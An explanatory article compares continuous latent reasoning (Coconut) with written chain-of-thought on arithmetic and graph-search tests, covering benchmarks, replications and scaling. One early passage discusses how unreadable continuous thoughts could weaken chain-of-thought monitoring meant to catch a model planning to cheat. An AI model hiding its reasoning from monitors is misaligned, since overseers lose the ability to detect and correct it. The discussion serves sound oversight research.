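# Continuous thought on graph search and on arithmetic word problems: why the results differ

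## What is continuous thought, and what do the three tests ask?

Continuous thought is a way for a language model to work through a problem without writing out the steps. A language model ordinarily produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On a hard question, it usually does better if it writes out intermediate steps and takes them back in as input before answering. Researchers call this chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, referred to here as written reasoning. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that replaces the written steps, developed at Meta and called Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought). It takes the vector of numbers that the model would have used to pick its next token and feeds it directly back to the model as the next input. Each such vector is one continuous thought.

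Coconut clearly beat written reasoning on ProsQA, a graph-search test that Hao and colleagues built. It was about level with written reasoning on ProntoQA, an older logic test, and did worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Hao and colleagues say Coconut won on ProsQA because one vector can hold several search paths at once. Nearly all of their experiments used the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards.

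### From a chosen word to a returned vector

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token of its input into a vector, the token's embedding. The embeddings pass up through a stack of layers, and at every position each layer can draw in information from earlier positions. The output of the top layer at position $t$ is the last hidden state, $h_t$, which in GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers. To get from there to a word, the model multiplies $h_t$ by an output matrix $W$. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

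$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks a token (always the most probable one, in these experiments), looks up its embedding, appends that to the input and runs again. If one word has a probability of 40% and another 35%, the next input is the embedding of the first word and contains no information about the second. Later positions can still use the internal states at earlier ones, so the model hasn't lost that information entirely, but it no longer enters at the first layer.

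Coconut skips the choice. A begin marker follows the question, and from there until an end marker the model feeds back $h_t$ itself. With the begin marker at position $i$, the input runs

$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. After the end marker the model goes back to ordinary decoding and writes its answer. The swap needs no extra machinery, because a hidden state has the same length as an embedding and the model's final normalisation step has already kept its values from growing too large. As for when to stop, Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that decides case by case and a fixed number of vectors. Both worked about equally well, and they kept the fixed number. Anyone curious about a continuous thought can still compute $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$ and see which words it lies closest to, but this vocabulary readout is a probe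 for researchers and plays no part in how the model runs.

Replacing written reasoning with continuous thoughts could make a model harder to oversee, so if it doesn't improve accuracy, speed is about the only reason to do it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, explains that information inside a transformer moves only upward through the layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to return to the lower layers through the written text. People or other programs can read that text and catch a model that plans to cheat, although the text can omit what really drove the answer. Continuous thoughts provide another route back to the lower layers, which nobody can read directly, and Korbak and colleagues warn that models of this kind could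 lose the safety advantage of written reasoning. It is less certain how much monitoring would suffer. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) put hints containing the answer into the questions they gave one-billion-parameter models. How well they could detect reliance on the hint depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text or in vectors. Commercial developers may also be moving away from readable reasoning. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

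### The staged curriculum

Ordinary training never gives a model its own hidden state as an input, and Hao and colleagues found that training on questions and answers alone doesn't teach it to use one. So they train it on written solutions and remove the steps in stages, an idea adapted from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). In the initial stage, the solutions are complete. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ continuous thoughts replace the first $k$ steps, where $c$ is the number of vectors per deleted step. The remaining steps and the answer stay as text.

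One of the GSM8K problems shows the progression. John cuts his grass to 2 inches. It grows half an inch a month, and each time it reaches 4 inches he has it cut back again, for 100 dollars. How much does he pay in a year? The written solution has four equations: 4-2=2 gives the inches of growth between cuts, 2/.5=4 the months this takes, 12/4=3 the number of cuts in a year, and 100*3=300 the cost. With $c = 2$, the setting for arithmetic, the stages look like this:

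| Stage | Between the question and the answer "300" |
|---|---|
| Initial | 4-2=2, 2/.5=4, 12/4=3, 100*3=300 |
| 1 | 2 continuous thoughts, then 2/.5=4, 12/4=3, 100*3=300 |
| 2 | 4 continuous thoughts, then 12/4=3, 100*3=300 |
| 3 | 6 continuous thoughts, then 100*3=300 |
| Last | 6 continuous thoughts |

The last stage deletes any remaining text without adding vectors. Hao and colleagues included it for the minority of problems with more than three steps. John's problem is one of them, so this stage deletes his final multiplication. For the two logic tests, they set $c = 1$ and used six stages because no problem needs more than six steps. Both schedules end with six continuous thoughts. At test time, the model runs all six on every question, including those whose written solution had only three steps.

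The training loss is the standard one for language models, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to each correct next token, except that it leaves out the question and the continuous thoughts. At stage 1 of John's problem, no part of the loss measures whether the two vectors encode 4-2=2. Training changes the vectors only through their effect on the equations that come after. The gradient (the signal used to adjust each weight) can run from the later text back through every vector because no choice of a word breaks the path. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective does not push a continuous thought to compress the deleted step. The vectors might carry the 2, the 4 that comes next, or very little if the model can work out the rest from the question, and the method does not determine which.

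Training this way takes more passes through the network because each vector is the input for the next. A stage with $n$ continuous thoughts takes $n + 1$ passes, one after another, while ordinary training on written steps handles a whole text in a single pass. On arithmetic, the initial stage lasted six epochs (an epoch is one run through the training data) and each later stage lasted three. On the logic tests, every stage lasted five. The model then stayed in its final stage until epoch 50, and Hao and colleagues kept the version that scored best on held-out validation questions.

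### The three tests

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems like John's. The answer can be any number, so guessing gains almost nothing. The training examples come from GSM8K-Aug, a much larger synthetic set of 385,620 problems. Ferreira and colleagues note that GPT-4 generated these problems. The version commonly used for this research keeps the equations and drops the sentences around them, because models trained with the sentences score lower. Hao and colleagues object to reasoning in words partly because they think most words in a chain serve fluency rather than reasoning. This version already leaves those words out, so the written reasoning that Coconut is compared with is very terse.

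The logic tests involve no calculation. ProntoQA comes from Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, who wrote a program that generates a small hierarchy of concepts, walks through it to produce a proof, and translates both into simple English. In the version that Hao and colleagues used, the concepts have invented names, which keeps real-world knowledge out of it. One question gives some two dozen facts about zumpuses, gorpuses and the like, adds that Stella is a zumpus, and asks whether it is true or false that Stella is not floral. The solution is a chain:

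Stella → zumpus → gorpus → rompus → yumpus → lorpus → floral

The statement is therefore false. Other facts in the question don't help answer it. For instance, Stella is also a brimpus, and brimpuses are impuses, but the question gives no further rule about impuses. The program is equally likely to ask about the conclusion or its negation, so guessing is right 50% of the time. There are 9,000 training questions and 800 test questions.

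Hao and colleagues made ProsQA because they wanted a test with more ways to go wrong. It keeps the invented names but asks which of two categories someone belongs to. In their example, 23 statements precede the question "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Tom is a terpus and a dumpus. No statement leads on from dumpus, but four lead on from terpus, to fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus. Lorpus is a dead end, and fompus leads only to yerpus, another dead end. Brimpus leads to lempus, and gerpus also leads there through brimpus. The shortest solution is Tom → terpus → brimpus → lempus. Tom has no path to scrompus, although Alex, who appears in the same question, does: Alex is a rempus, every rempus is a rorpus, and every rorpus is a scrompus.

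Each person or category is a node in a directed graph without loops, and each statement is an edge. The average ProsQA graph has 23 nodes and 36 edges, so Tom's question is relatively easy. The shortest path to the right answer averages 3.8 steps, and there are 1.6 such paths on average. ProsQA has 17,886 training questions, 300 validation questions and 500 test questions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) later retrained Coconut on all three tests. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, they report that the written solutions have six steps on ProntoQA, three to six steps on ProsQA, and one to eight equations on GSM8K-Aug.

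The way ProsQA graphs are built affects what a model can learn from them. A program starts with two unconnected nodes, which we can call Tom and Alex, and adds the others one by one. For each new node, it draws the number of parents from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, then picks them from the existing nodes, favoring deep ones so that the chains grow long. In 35% of cases it excludes Alex and all his descendants as parents, in another 35% it excludes Tom and all his descendants, and in the remaining 30% it can pick any existing node. This produces two families of similar size with some overlap. The right answer is an end point that descends from Tom but not Alex, and the wrong answer is one that descends from Alex but not Tom. Hao and colleagues balanced the families to keep the model from using a shortcut, meaning a way to find the answer without following the path. They also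 shuffled the order of the two options, so random guessing again gives 50% accuracy.

### The methods that Coconut competes with

Besides written reasoning, a natural baseline for Coconut is a direct-answer model (no-CoT), which trains only on questions and answers and replies immediately. A pause-token model also trains without written steps, but it has a filler token between the question and answer, repeated as many times as Coconut has continuous thoughts. These tokens give the network extra positions at which to compute. However, each one has the same learned embedding, so the model never feeds the upper layers' results back in as input.

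iCoT, short for implicit chain of thought, is the method of Deng and colleagues from which Coconut's curriculum descends. It starts with a model that writes its steps, deletes them gradually from the front, and puts nothing in their place. Deng and colleagues illustrate it with 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 48 + 360. They write numbers with the digits reversed, so the model first learns to produce "8 4 + 0 6 3" and then the answer "8 0 4". Next it trains on the same example without the leading 8, then without the 4, and so on until it goes from the question straight to the answer. Each deletion makes the task abruptly harder. To soften the jolt they reset the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, because it relies on running statistics that a deletion makes obsolete, and now and then they delete a few tokens more than the schedule requires. Deleting from the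 end of the chain instead of the front worked worse.

At test time, iCoT and direct-answer models both answer without written steps, yet their scores can differ widely. GPT-2 Small with direct-answer training solved 29% of four-digit by four-digit multiplications. After iCoT training it solved all of them, and 99% of the nine-digit ones. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that written steps guide the model during training as well as serving as a scratchpad when it answers. iCoT keeps only the guidance. Coconut keeps the guidance too, so a good score for Coconut doesn't by itself prove that the continuous thoughts do anything.

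For this reason Hao and colleagues also trained three altered versions of their method. The first skips the curriculum and goes directly to the final stage. The second follows the curriculum but has no continuous thoughts, so it is nearly the same as iCoT, except that training removes whole steps at a time instead of single tokens. The third, called the pause-token control here, matters most for what follows. It keeps the curriculum but replaces each continuous thought with a filler token.

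| Set-up | Written steps in training | Between question and answer at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (CoT) | all, throughout | the steps, as text |
| Direct answer (no-CoT) | none | nothing |
| Pause tokens | none | filler tokens |
| iCoT | removed token by token | nothing |
| Coconut | removed step by step | continuous thoughts |
| Coconut without curriculum | none | continuous thoughts |
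| Coconut without thoughts | removed step by step | nothing |
| Pause-token control | removed step by step | filler tokens |

Coconut trains on written solutions and uses the six vectors at test time, while the direct-answer model does neither, so either difference or both could cause a gap between their scores. Coconut and its pause-token control go through the same examples in the same stages, and both have extra positions to compute at, but only Coconut feeds its hidden state back.

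## What did the experiments measure on each task?

Hao and colleagues graded these models on the final answer alone, so a right answer counted even if the steps before it were wrong. GPT-2 Small scored as follows with the three main methods:

| Test | Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens generated | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Written reasoning | 42.9 ± 0.2 | 25.0 | 0.26 |
| | Coconut | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 8.2 | 0.09 |
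| | Direct answer | 16.5 ± 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| ProntoQA | Written reasoning | 98.8 ± 0.8 | 92.5 | 0.85 |
| | Coconut | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.11 |
| | Direct answer | 93.8 ± 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| ProsQA | Written reasoning | 77.5 ± 1.9 | 49.4 | 0.47 |
| | Coconut | 97.0 ± 0.3 | 14.2 | 0.15 |
| | Direct answer | 76.7 ± 1.0 | 8.2 | 0.08 |

On GSM8K, Coconut scored 8.8 points below written reasoning, a gap of about 116 of the 1,319 test problems, but doubled the direct-answer score. Writing out the steps raised GPT-2's score by 26.4 points over answering directly, and Coconut achieved about two thirds of that gain without writing any steps.

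On ProsQA, Coconut scored 19.5 points higher than written reasoning, a difference of nearly 100 of the 500 questions. The lead is so large partly because written reasoning did badly, scoring 77.5% on a test where guessing gets 50%. That is less than a point above GPT-2's score when it answered directly, even though it wrote about 40 more tokens per question.

Hao and colleagues claim higher accuracy with fewer tokens on both logic tests, but the ProntoQA result is weak evidence, so the claimed advantage on logic depends mostly on ProsQA. On ProntoQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by one percentage point, or eight questions out of 800, and the error bar on the written-reasoning score is 0.8 points. There was also little room to improve, since written reasoning already scored 98.8% and even the direct-answer model scored 93.8%.

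The error bars themselves need some care, because Hao and colleagues don't say what the ± figures stand for or how many training runs lie behind them. On GSM8K they can't be the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test problems. For a score of 42.9% on 1,319 problems, the standard error from that source alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.429 \times 0.571}{1319}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points, seven times the 0.2 in the table. Most likely the ± figures describe how much the score varied between repeated training runs. If so, they understate how far a score might move on a fresh set of questions.

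### Tokens and time

The token counts include the continuous thoughts. Coconut's count is always the direct-answer count plus six, because the model runs six vectors and then writes the same kind of answer. Each vector takes one pass through the network, as a written token does, so Coconut saves time only by taking fewer passes. The timings support this, since nearly every method took roughly a hundredth of a second per token when Hao and colleagues ran one question at a time on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they used a standard software library's generation routine for the two baselines only.

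How much time Coconut saves depends on how wordy the written solutions are. On GSM8K, where the written steps are bare equations, Coconut was about three times as fast as written reasoning. On ProntoQA, where the written solution states every rule and conclusion in full ("Stella is a gorpus. Gorpuses are rompuses."), it was almost eight times as fast. A terser version of the same proof would have narrowed the gap on ProntoQA without continuous thoughts.

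Hao and colleagues defend the GSM8K result as a better trade between accuracy and speed. They trained other models to skip the first one, two, three or all of the written steps. Accuracy fell quickly as these models wrote less, and Coconut lost much less accuracy for a similar reduction in writing. The defense is fair if speed matters most, but someone who mainly wants the right answer would still choose the written steps, which took GPT-2 a quarter of a second.

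Running Coconut for longer also doesn't seem to recover the lost accuracy. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports results for Coconut models trained with different numbers of continuous thoughts on grade-school arithmetic. Accuracy was 32.65% with both six and 21 thoughts, but the speed-up fell from 3.14 times to 1.38 times. The settings in between scored from 31.3% to 33.5%, with no upward trend.

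### Replications on GPT-2

Three other teams have retrained both methods on GPT-2 and got much the same numbers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reran the original experiments under the original settings. They are critics of Coconut, which they call "a pseudo-reasoning mechanism", so they had no obvious reason to flatter it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also covered all three tests. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, left out ProntoQA. Each cell below gives the accuracy of written reasoning first and Coconut second:

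| Team | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 42.9 / 34.1 | 98.8 / 99.8 | 77.5 / 97.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 42.0 / 34.2 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 77.7 / 96.3 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 41.6 / 33.1 | 99.3 / 99.0 | 74.2 / 98.0 |
| Aswal and colleagues | 41.9 / 35.7 | – | 79.0 / 98.0 |

Continuous thought trails written reasoning by 6.2 to 8.8 points on GSM8K and leads it by 18.6 to 23.8 points on ProsQA. Its one-point lead on ProntoQA disappeared in both replications, where written reasoning scored a fraction of a point higher, so the two are best treated as tied on that task.

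Dilgren and Wiegreffe also retrained the direct-answer model. It scored 16.8% on GSM8K and 76.0% on ProsQA, close to the original figures, and 87.9% on ProntoQA, about six points below the original. Their written-reasoning model did slightly worse on ProsQA than the direct-answer model.

Aswal and colleagues report sampling uncertainty, which the original table probably lacks. They computed 95% intervals from 1,000 random resamples of their results. On GSM8K, written reasoning scored 41.9 ± 2.7 and Coconut scored 35.7 ± 2.5. On ProsQA, written reasoning scored 79.0 ± 3.6 and Coconut scored 98.0 ± 1.3. The intervals don't overlap on either task, so luck with the test questions is a poor explanation for either gap. However, these teams followed the original recipe closely, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe used Hao and colleagues' own training code, so a quirk in the recipe or in the ProsQA data would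 affect all the results alike.

### What the comparison holds fixed

In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 runs, written reasoning and Coconut used the same base model, training questions, written solutions, learning rate and batch size. However, Coconut trained for 50 epochs, while the written-reasoning and direct-answer models trained for 25 each. Hao and colleagues describe a 50-epoch schedule for Coconut but don't give a separate one for the baselines.

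On arithmetic, Coconut also gets extra training that the original description of the curriculum doesn't make obvious. According to *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), the reference code starts Coconut from a model that has already learned to write its steps. That replication spent 25 epochs on written solutions, picked the checkpoint with the best validation score, and only then began to replace steps with vectors. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same two phases, with 25 epochs for each on GPT-2. In these set-ups, Coconut gets more training than the model that beats it on GSM8K, so the amount of training can't explain why Coconut does worse.

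More training could explain some of Coconut's lead on ProsQA. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained GPT-2 with both methods for 50 epochs, and Coconut still scored 99.0% to written reasoning's 85.3%. These scores come from the same 300 validation questions the team used to choose the best checkpoint, which tends to push scores up. So the 85.3% doesn't show that longer training raises written reasoning above the 77.5% in the original table. The comparison between the two methods is fairer, and Coconut led by nearly 14 points.

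Even with equal epochs, the written-reasoning model and Coconut train on different targets. The written-reasoning model trains on whole solutions in every epoch, while Coconut trains on the answer alone for the last 20 of its 50 epochs on ProsQA and for about 35 on GSM8K. A large part of Coconut's training is therefore on producing the answer, which is what the test measures. The direct-answer model trains only on answers and never on written solutions, so the difference between its score and Coconut's doesn't measure the effect of the vectors alone.

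The number of training runs is the least clear part of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues and Dilgren and Wiegreffe each give one score per model, with no measure of spread. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) for their fine-tuned models. They describe this as consistent with the original Coconut paper, but that is hard to reconcile with the ± figures in that paper's table. The agreement between four teams is better evidence that the results are stable than any one paper's error bars.

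### Larger models

When the base model gets bigger, written reasoning's lead over Coconut on arithmetic grows, and Coconut's lead on ProsQA nearly vanishes.

For GSM8K, Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated their experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. They compared their results with those of Shen and colleagues, who published a Coconut score for the same model in 2025 alongside their own method, CODI. Hao and colleagues tried two larger Llama models but reported no written-reasoning score for either.

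| Model | Team | Direct answer (%) | Coconut (%) | Written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 16.8 | 33.1 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 30.1 | 35.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Shen and colleagues | 30.9 | 45.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Hao and colleagues | 26.0 | 31.7 | – |
| Llama 3-8B | Hao and colleagues | 42.2 | 43.6 | – |

The two teams that used Llama-3.2-1B report scores within about two points of each other for direct answers and written reasoning, but their Coconut scores differ by almost ten points. Hao and colleagues never trained a model of this size, so there is no original score to compare these with. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that Shen and colleagues used different training settings, and trust their own 35.7% because it is close to the 31.7% that Hao and colleagues got from the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

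That is weak support, because both of the 3-billion-parameter model's scores may be lower than it could achieve. Hao and colleagues trained their Llama models briefly, with three epochs on written solutions and one for each later stage. With direct answers, the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 26.0%, which is lower than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result from a model about a third of its size. A better-tuned Coconut might well reach 45.3%.

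The arithmetic gap between Coconut and written steps is larger on Llama-3.2-1B than on GPT-2, whichever of the disputed figures is used. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's runs, the gap was 8.5 points on GPT-2. On Llama-3.2-1B, it is 23.7 points by their figures and 16.3 by those of Shen and colleagues. Coconut achieved about two thirds of the accuracy gain that written steps give over answering directly on GPT-2. On the Llama model, it achieved about a fifth of that gain by Dilgren and Wiegreffe's figures, or just under half by those of Shen and colleagues.

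At 8 billion parameters, Coconut beat the direct answer by only 1.4 points, or about 18 test problems, a difference that could be due to chance. Its score of 43.6% is also well below the 59.4% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe got from a one-billion-parameter model writing out its steps, although the two teams trained their models differently. Hao and colleagues suggest that switching to vectors is harder for larger models because they have had so much training on language. Another possible reason is that the team gave the Llama models one continuous thought per step, where GPT-2 had two, and trained them for far fewer epochs. Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise cut Coconut's training from 50 epochs to 10 when they moved from GPT-2 to Llama on this test. None of these experiments varied model size while keeping the training schedule the same, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from lighter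 training.

In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's runs, replacing GPT-2 with Llama-3.2-1B raised the accuracy of written reasoning on ProsQA from 74.2% to 95.2%, while Coconut's went from 98.0% to 97.6%. Coconut's lead shrank from 23.8 points to 2.4, or 12 questions out of 500. The direct-answer model also improved, to 87.8%. On ProntoQA, the direct-answer model scored highest at 99.8%, compared with 99.6% for written reasoning and 98.8% for Coconut, so the differences on that test are now too small to separate the methods at this model size.

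Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a similar pattern on ProsQA with SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They trained both methods for 50 epochs at each size and scored them on the validation questions:

| Model | Written reasoning (%) | Coconut (%) | Coconut's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 20.6 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 13.7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 1.7 |

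On the largest model, the gap is five questions out of 300. Coconut had almost no room left to improve, so we can't tell from ProsQA whether it would keep an advantage on harder graphs. But the gap narrowed because written reasoning improved by more than 25 points between the smallest model and the largest. Its trouble with these graphs on GPT-2 therefore doesn't reflect a fixed limit of reasoning in words.

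## Why does written reasoning do badly on ProsQA?

Writing out the steps more than doubled GPT-2's score on arithmetic but added less than a point on ProsQA. This is probably because ProsQA gives the model many more chances to choose a wrong step than ProntoQA does. Solution length is unlikely to be the reason, because GPT-2 can copy out a long chain of rules accurately. On ProntoQA, it wrote almost twice as many tokens per question as on ProsQA and still got nearly every answer right.

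### How the written chains fail

Hao and colleagues sorted the written chains into four categories. For the question about Tom, who is a lempus and not a scrompus, they would look like this:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct path | One of the shortest routes to the right answer | Tom → terpus → brimpus → lempus |
| Longer path | A valid route to the right answer, with a detour | Tom → terpus → gerpus → brimpus → lempus |
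| Invented edge ("hallucination") | A step that the question doesn't state, or steps that don't connect | Tom → terpus → lorpus → lempus |
| Wrong target | True statements that lead somewhere else | Tom → terpus → fompus → yerpus |

The model trained on written reasoning often invented edges or ended at the wrong target. Hao and colleagues trace both errors to mistakes early in the chain, and illustrate this with a test question about someone called Alex (not the Alex in Tom's question). This Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus, so there are four ways to begin. The text model followed a branch into a dead end and then wrote "Every yumpus is a rempus", which the question doesn't state. When Hao and colleagues made Coconut switch to text after one continuous thought, it also went wrong, ending at an irrelevant category, but after two it wrote a correct path.

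### Choosing before searching

Tom's question shows why the early steps are so hard. Terpus and dumpus are both legitimate first steps, but dumpus is a dead end, and so are two of the four continuations from terpus. A third, gerpus, branches into one step that leads to lempus and one dead end, and the fourth leads to lempus. Someone who picked at random at every fork would reach lempus only 3 times in 16. To pick well, the model has to work out which branch leads to lempus, which already requires solving the problem.

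This may be why written reasoning and direct answers score similarly. The direct-answer model has to find the answer while it processes the question. The text model has to do much of the same search before it writes its first step, and the later steps can't help it choose that first one.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the vocabulary readout to a GPT-2 model trained on written reasoning as it answered five-step ProsQA questions. The correct next category dominated at the early steps, and the final answer dominated only at the last step. They take this as the expected pattern for step-by-step reasoning. It's weak evidence about planning, though, because a model about to write the next category should favor that category whether or not it has already computed the end of the chain.

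Hao and colleagues tested the idea that early choices are harder by measuring how well Coconut could evaluate different nodes. They made it switch to text after some continuous thoughts and took the probability it gave each possible next category as its estimate of how promising that node was. They compared these estimates with each node's height, defined as its shortest distance to any end point of the graph. (One figure caption uses the longest distance instead.) Near the end points, Coconut gave high probabilities to nodes that led to the answer and low probabilities to nodes that didn't. The difference was less clear for nodes higher up.

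They infer that delaying the choice helps. If the model can keep several options open for a step or two, the remaining candidates will be closer to the end points, where it can distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

The measurements fit that account, but they come from Coconut, not from the text model whose failures they are meant to explain. They may also reflect the puzzle more than the method. Brimpus is a single statement away from lempus, so judging it takes one lookup, while judging terpus takes several in a row. Any solver would probably find brimpus easier to judge. A text model could also put off a choice without vectors, by writing down several branches before settling on one, if it were trained to.

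### What ordinary training does to planning

Part of the difficulty may come from how language models learn from written solutions. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that this can stop a model from learning to plan.

Bachmann and Nagarajan used a very simple kind of graph, in which several separate paths leave a central node. The model gets a shuffled list of edges, the start and the goal, and has to write the only path that connects them. Only the first step involves a choice. After that, each node has one onward edge, so a model that can see the correct previous node only has to look up the next one. They call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do sums but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model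 has learned the lookup, it learns nothing about planning from the later steps and has to learn the whole search from the first step alone. That is very hard, because a partly correct search picks the first step no better than a guess does.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on up to 200,000 of these graphs until each model fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ paths, accuracy was about $1/d$, the same as random guessing. When they gave the models a randomly chosen first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even if it didn't lead to the goal.

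The same models did far better when they learned to write the path backwards from the goal. Every step is then a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task. So a model can fail at a search in text because of the order in which it learns to write the steps, even when it could easily learn to solve the search in text. Hiding the correct earlier steps during training also helped, but only on some of the easier graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later re-examination, still counts that partial success as evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

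The argument applies only partly to ProsQA. ProsQA has forks along the way as well as at the start, so planning helps at more than one step of each solution. Larger models also learn ProsQA from ordinary written solutions, with SmolLM2-1.7B reaching 98.3%, while GPT-2 Large failed completely on Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs. Teacher forcing could well have held GPT-2 Small back on ProsQA, but nobody has shown that it explains the low score.

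Writing the solution backwards wouldn't easily fix the problem either. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the model its goal, but a ProsQA question offers two possible goals, so the first word of a backwards solution would be the answer. To choose that word, the model would need to trace both options back. This is easy in Tom's question because every route back from lempus ends at Tom and no route back from scrompus does.

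### A baseline that never saw a search

The text model in the original comparison learned from one shortest path per question. Tom's solution, for example, doesn't mention dumpus or the dead end at lorpus. No training example shows how to give up on a branch and go back, which the text model needed to do when it hit a dead end in the question about Alex.

A written search would have been short here, because only ten statements are reachable from Tom. GPT-2 used roughly 11 tokens per written step on ProsQA, so writing out all ten would take about 110 tokens and, at the speed Hao and colleagues measured, about a second. Coconut would still be much faster, but the accuracy comparison would be more informative.

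Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning by Superposition* that the weakness of text is more fundamental, because a written step forces the model to pick one branch, which leads either to greedy mistakes or to a slow search with backtracking. They prove that a two-layer transformer can decide which node is reachable using $D$ continuous thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter (the longest distance between two connected nodes). With written steps, the best known result for a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs on the order of $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the number of nodes, though Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that fewer might be enough. This comparison concerns how long a text search takes, so it does not apply to a model that never attempts one.

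*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents Coconut's lead on ProsQA as a consequence of a theorem. The theorem assumes that written reasoning puts nearly all its probability on one option at each step, and concludes that it can't explore. But the assumption only rules out exploration within a single step. A model can be certain of every token it writes and still explore over a whole chain, for example by writing "try lorpus, dead end, go back, try brimpus".

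Experiments on other puzzles show that text models can learn to search this way. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They trained one model on 500,000 optimal solutions and another on 500,000 records of searches, complete with mistakes and backtracking. Only about 57% of those searches even found a solution, yet the model trained on them solved twice as many new problems. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, ran a similar comparison with records of A\*, a standard search algorithm, on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. The Sokoban figures below count only puzzles solved in the fewest possible moves:

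| Puzzle | Model size (parameters) | Trained on solutions only (%) | Trained on search records (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 250 million | 25.7 | 51.3 |
| Sokoban | 45 million | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| Sokoban | 175 million | 90.0 | 93.2 |

The benefit of search records varies a lot. If any solution to a Sokoban puzzle counts, the larger model did no better with search records (95.2%) than without them (95.7%). On mazes, search records helped most with 100,000 training examples or fewer, and models trained only on solutions partly caught up when they had more. ProsQA has fewer than 18,000 training questions, so if the same pattern holds there, search records could help considerably.

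Training on examples of backtracking might also help less than hoped. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), models trained this way learned poor search strategies from the examples and wrote far more than necessary. Training on a mixture of 32 strategies helped, as did leaving out the last step of each search. A good search baseline for ProsQA would therefore take some care to build.

Hao and colleagues cite the papers by Gandhi and colleagues and by Lehnert and colleagues, and three of them also co-wrote the A\* paper. Yet none of their baselines was trained on search records, and a brief literature search turned up no later test of such a text model on ProsQA.

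The closest evidence comes from a different kind of text generator. *Plan Canvas* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 652-million-parameter model that starts from noise and refines every position of its output together, so it doesn't have to settle the first step before working on the last. It scored 87.6% on ProsQA when it answered directly. After training to produce a compact version of the usual proof, with no search in it, the model scored 88.2% with the proof after the answer, 91.4% with the proof before it, and 96.8% when the proof had a fixed amount of space and the answer always began at the same position.

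These are single training runs on a model five times the size of GPT-2 Small. The model also works on vectors and turns them into words only at the end, so it isn't written reasoning in the usual sense. Still, scores differed by almost nine points depending on how Niu and colleagues laid out the same proofs, so a single text baseline is a poor measure of what written proofs can do. Grading only the answer also hides flawed proofs. In the 91.4% version, the model answered 17% of all questions correctly but gave a broken path or none.

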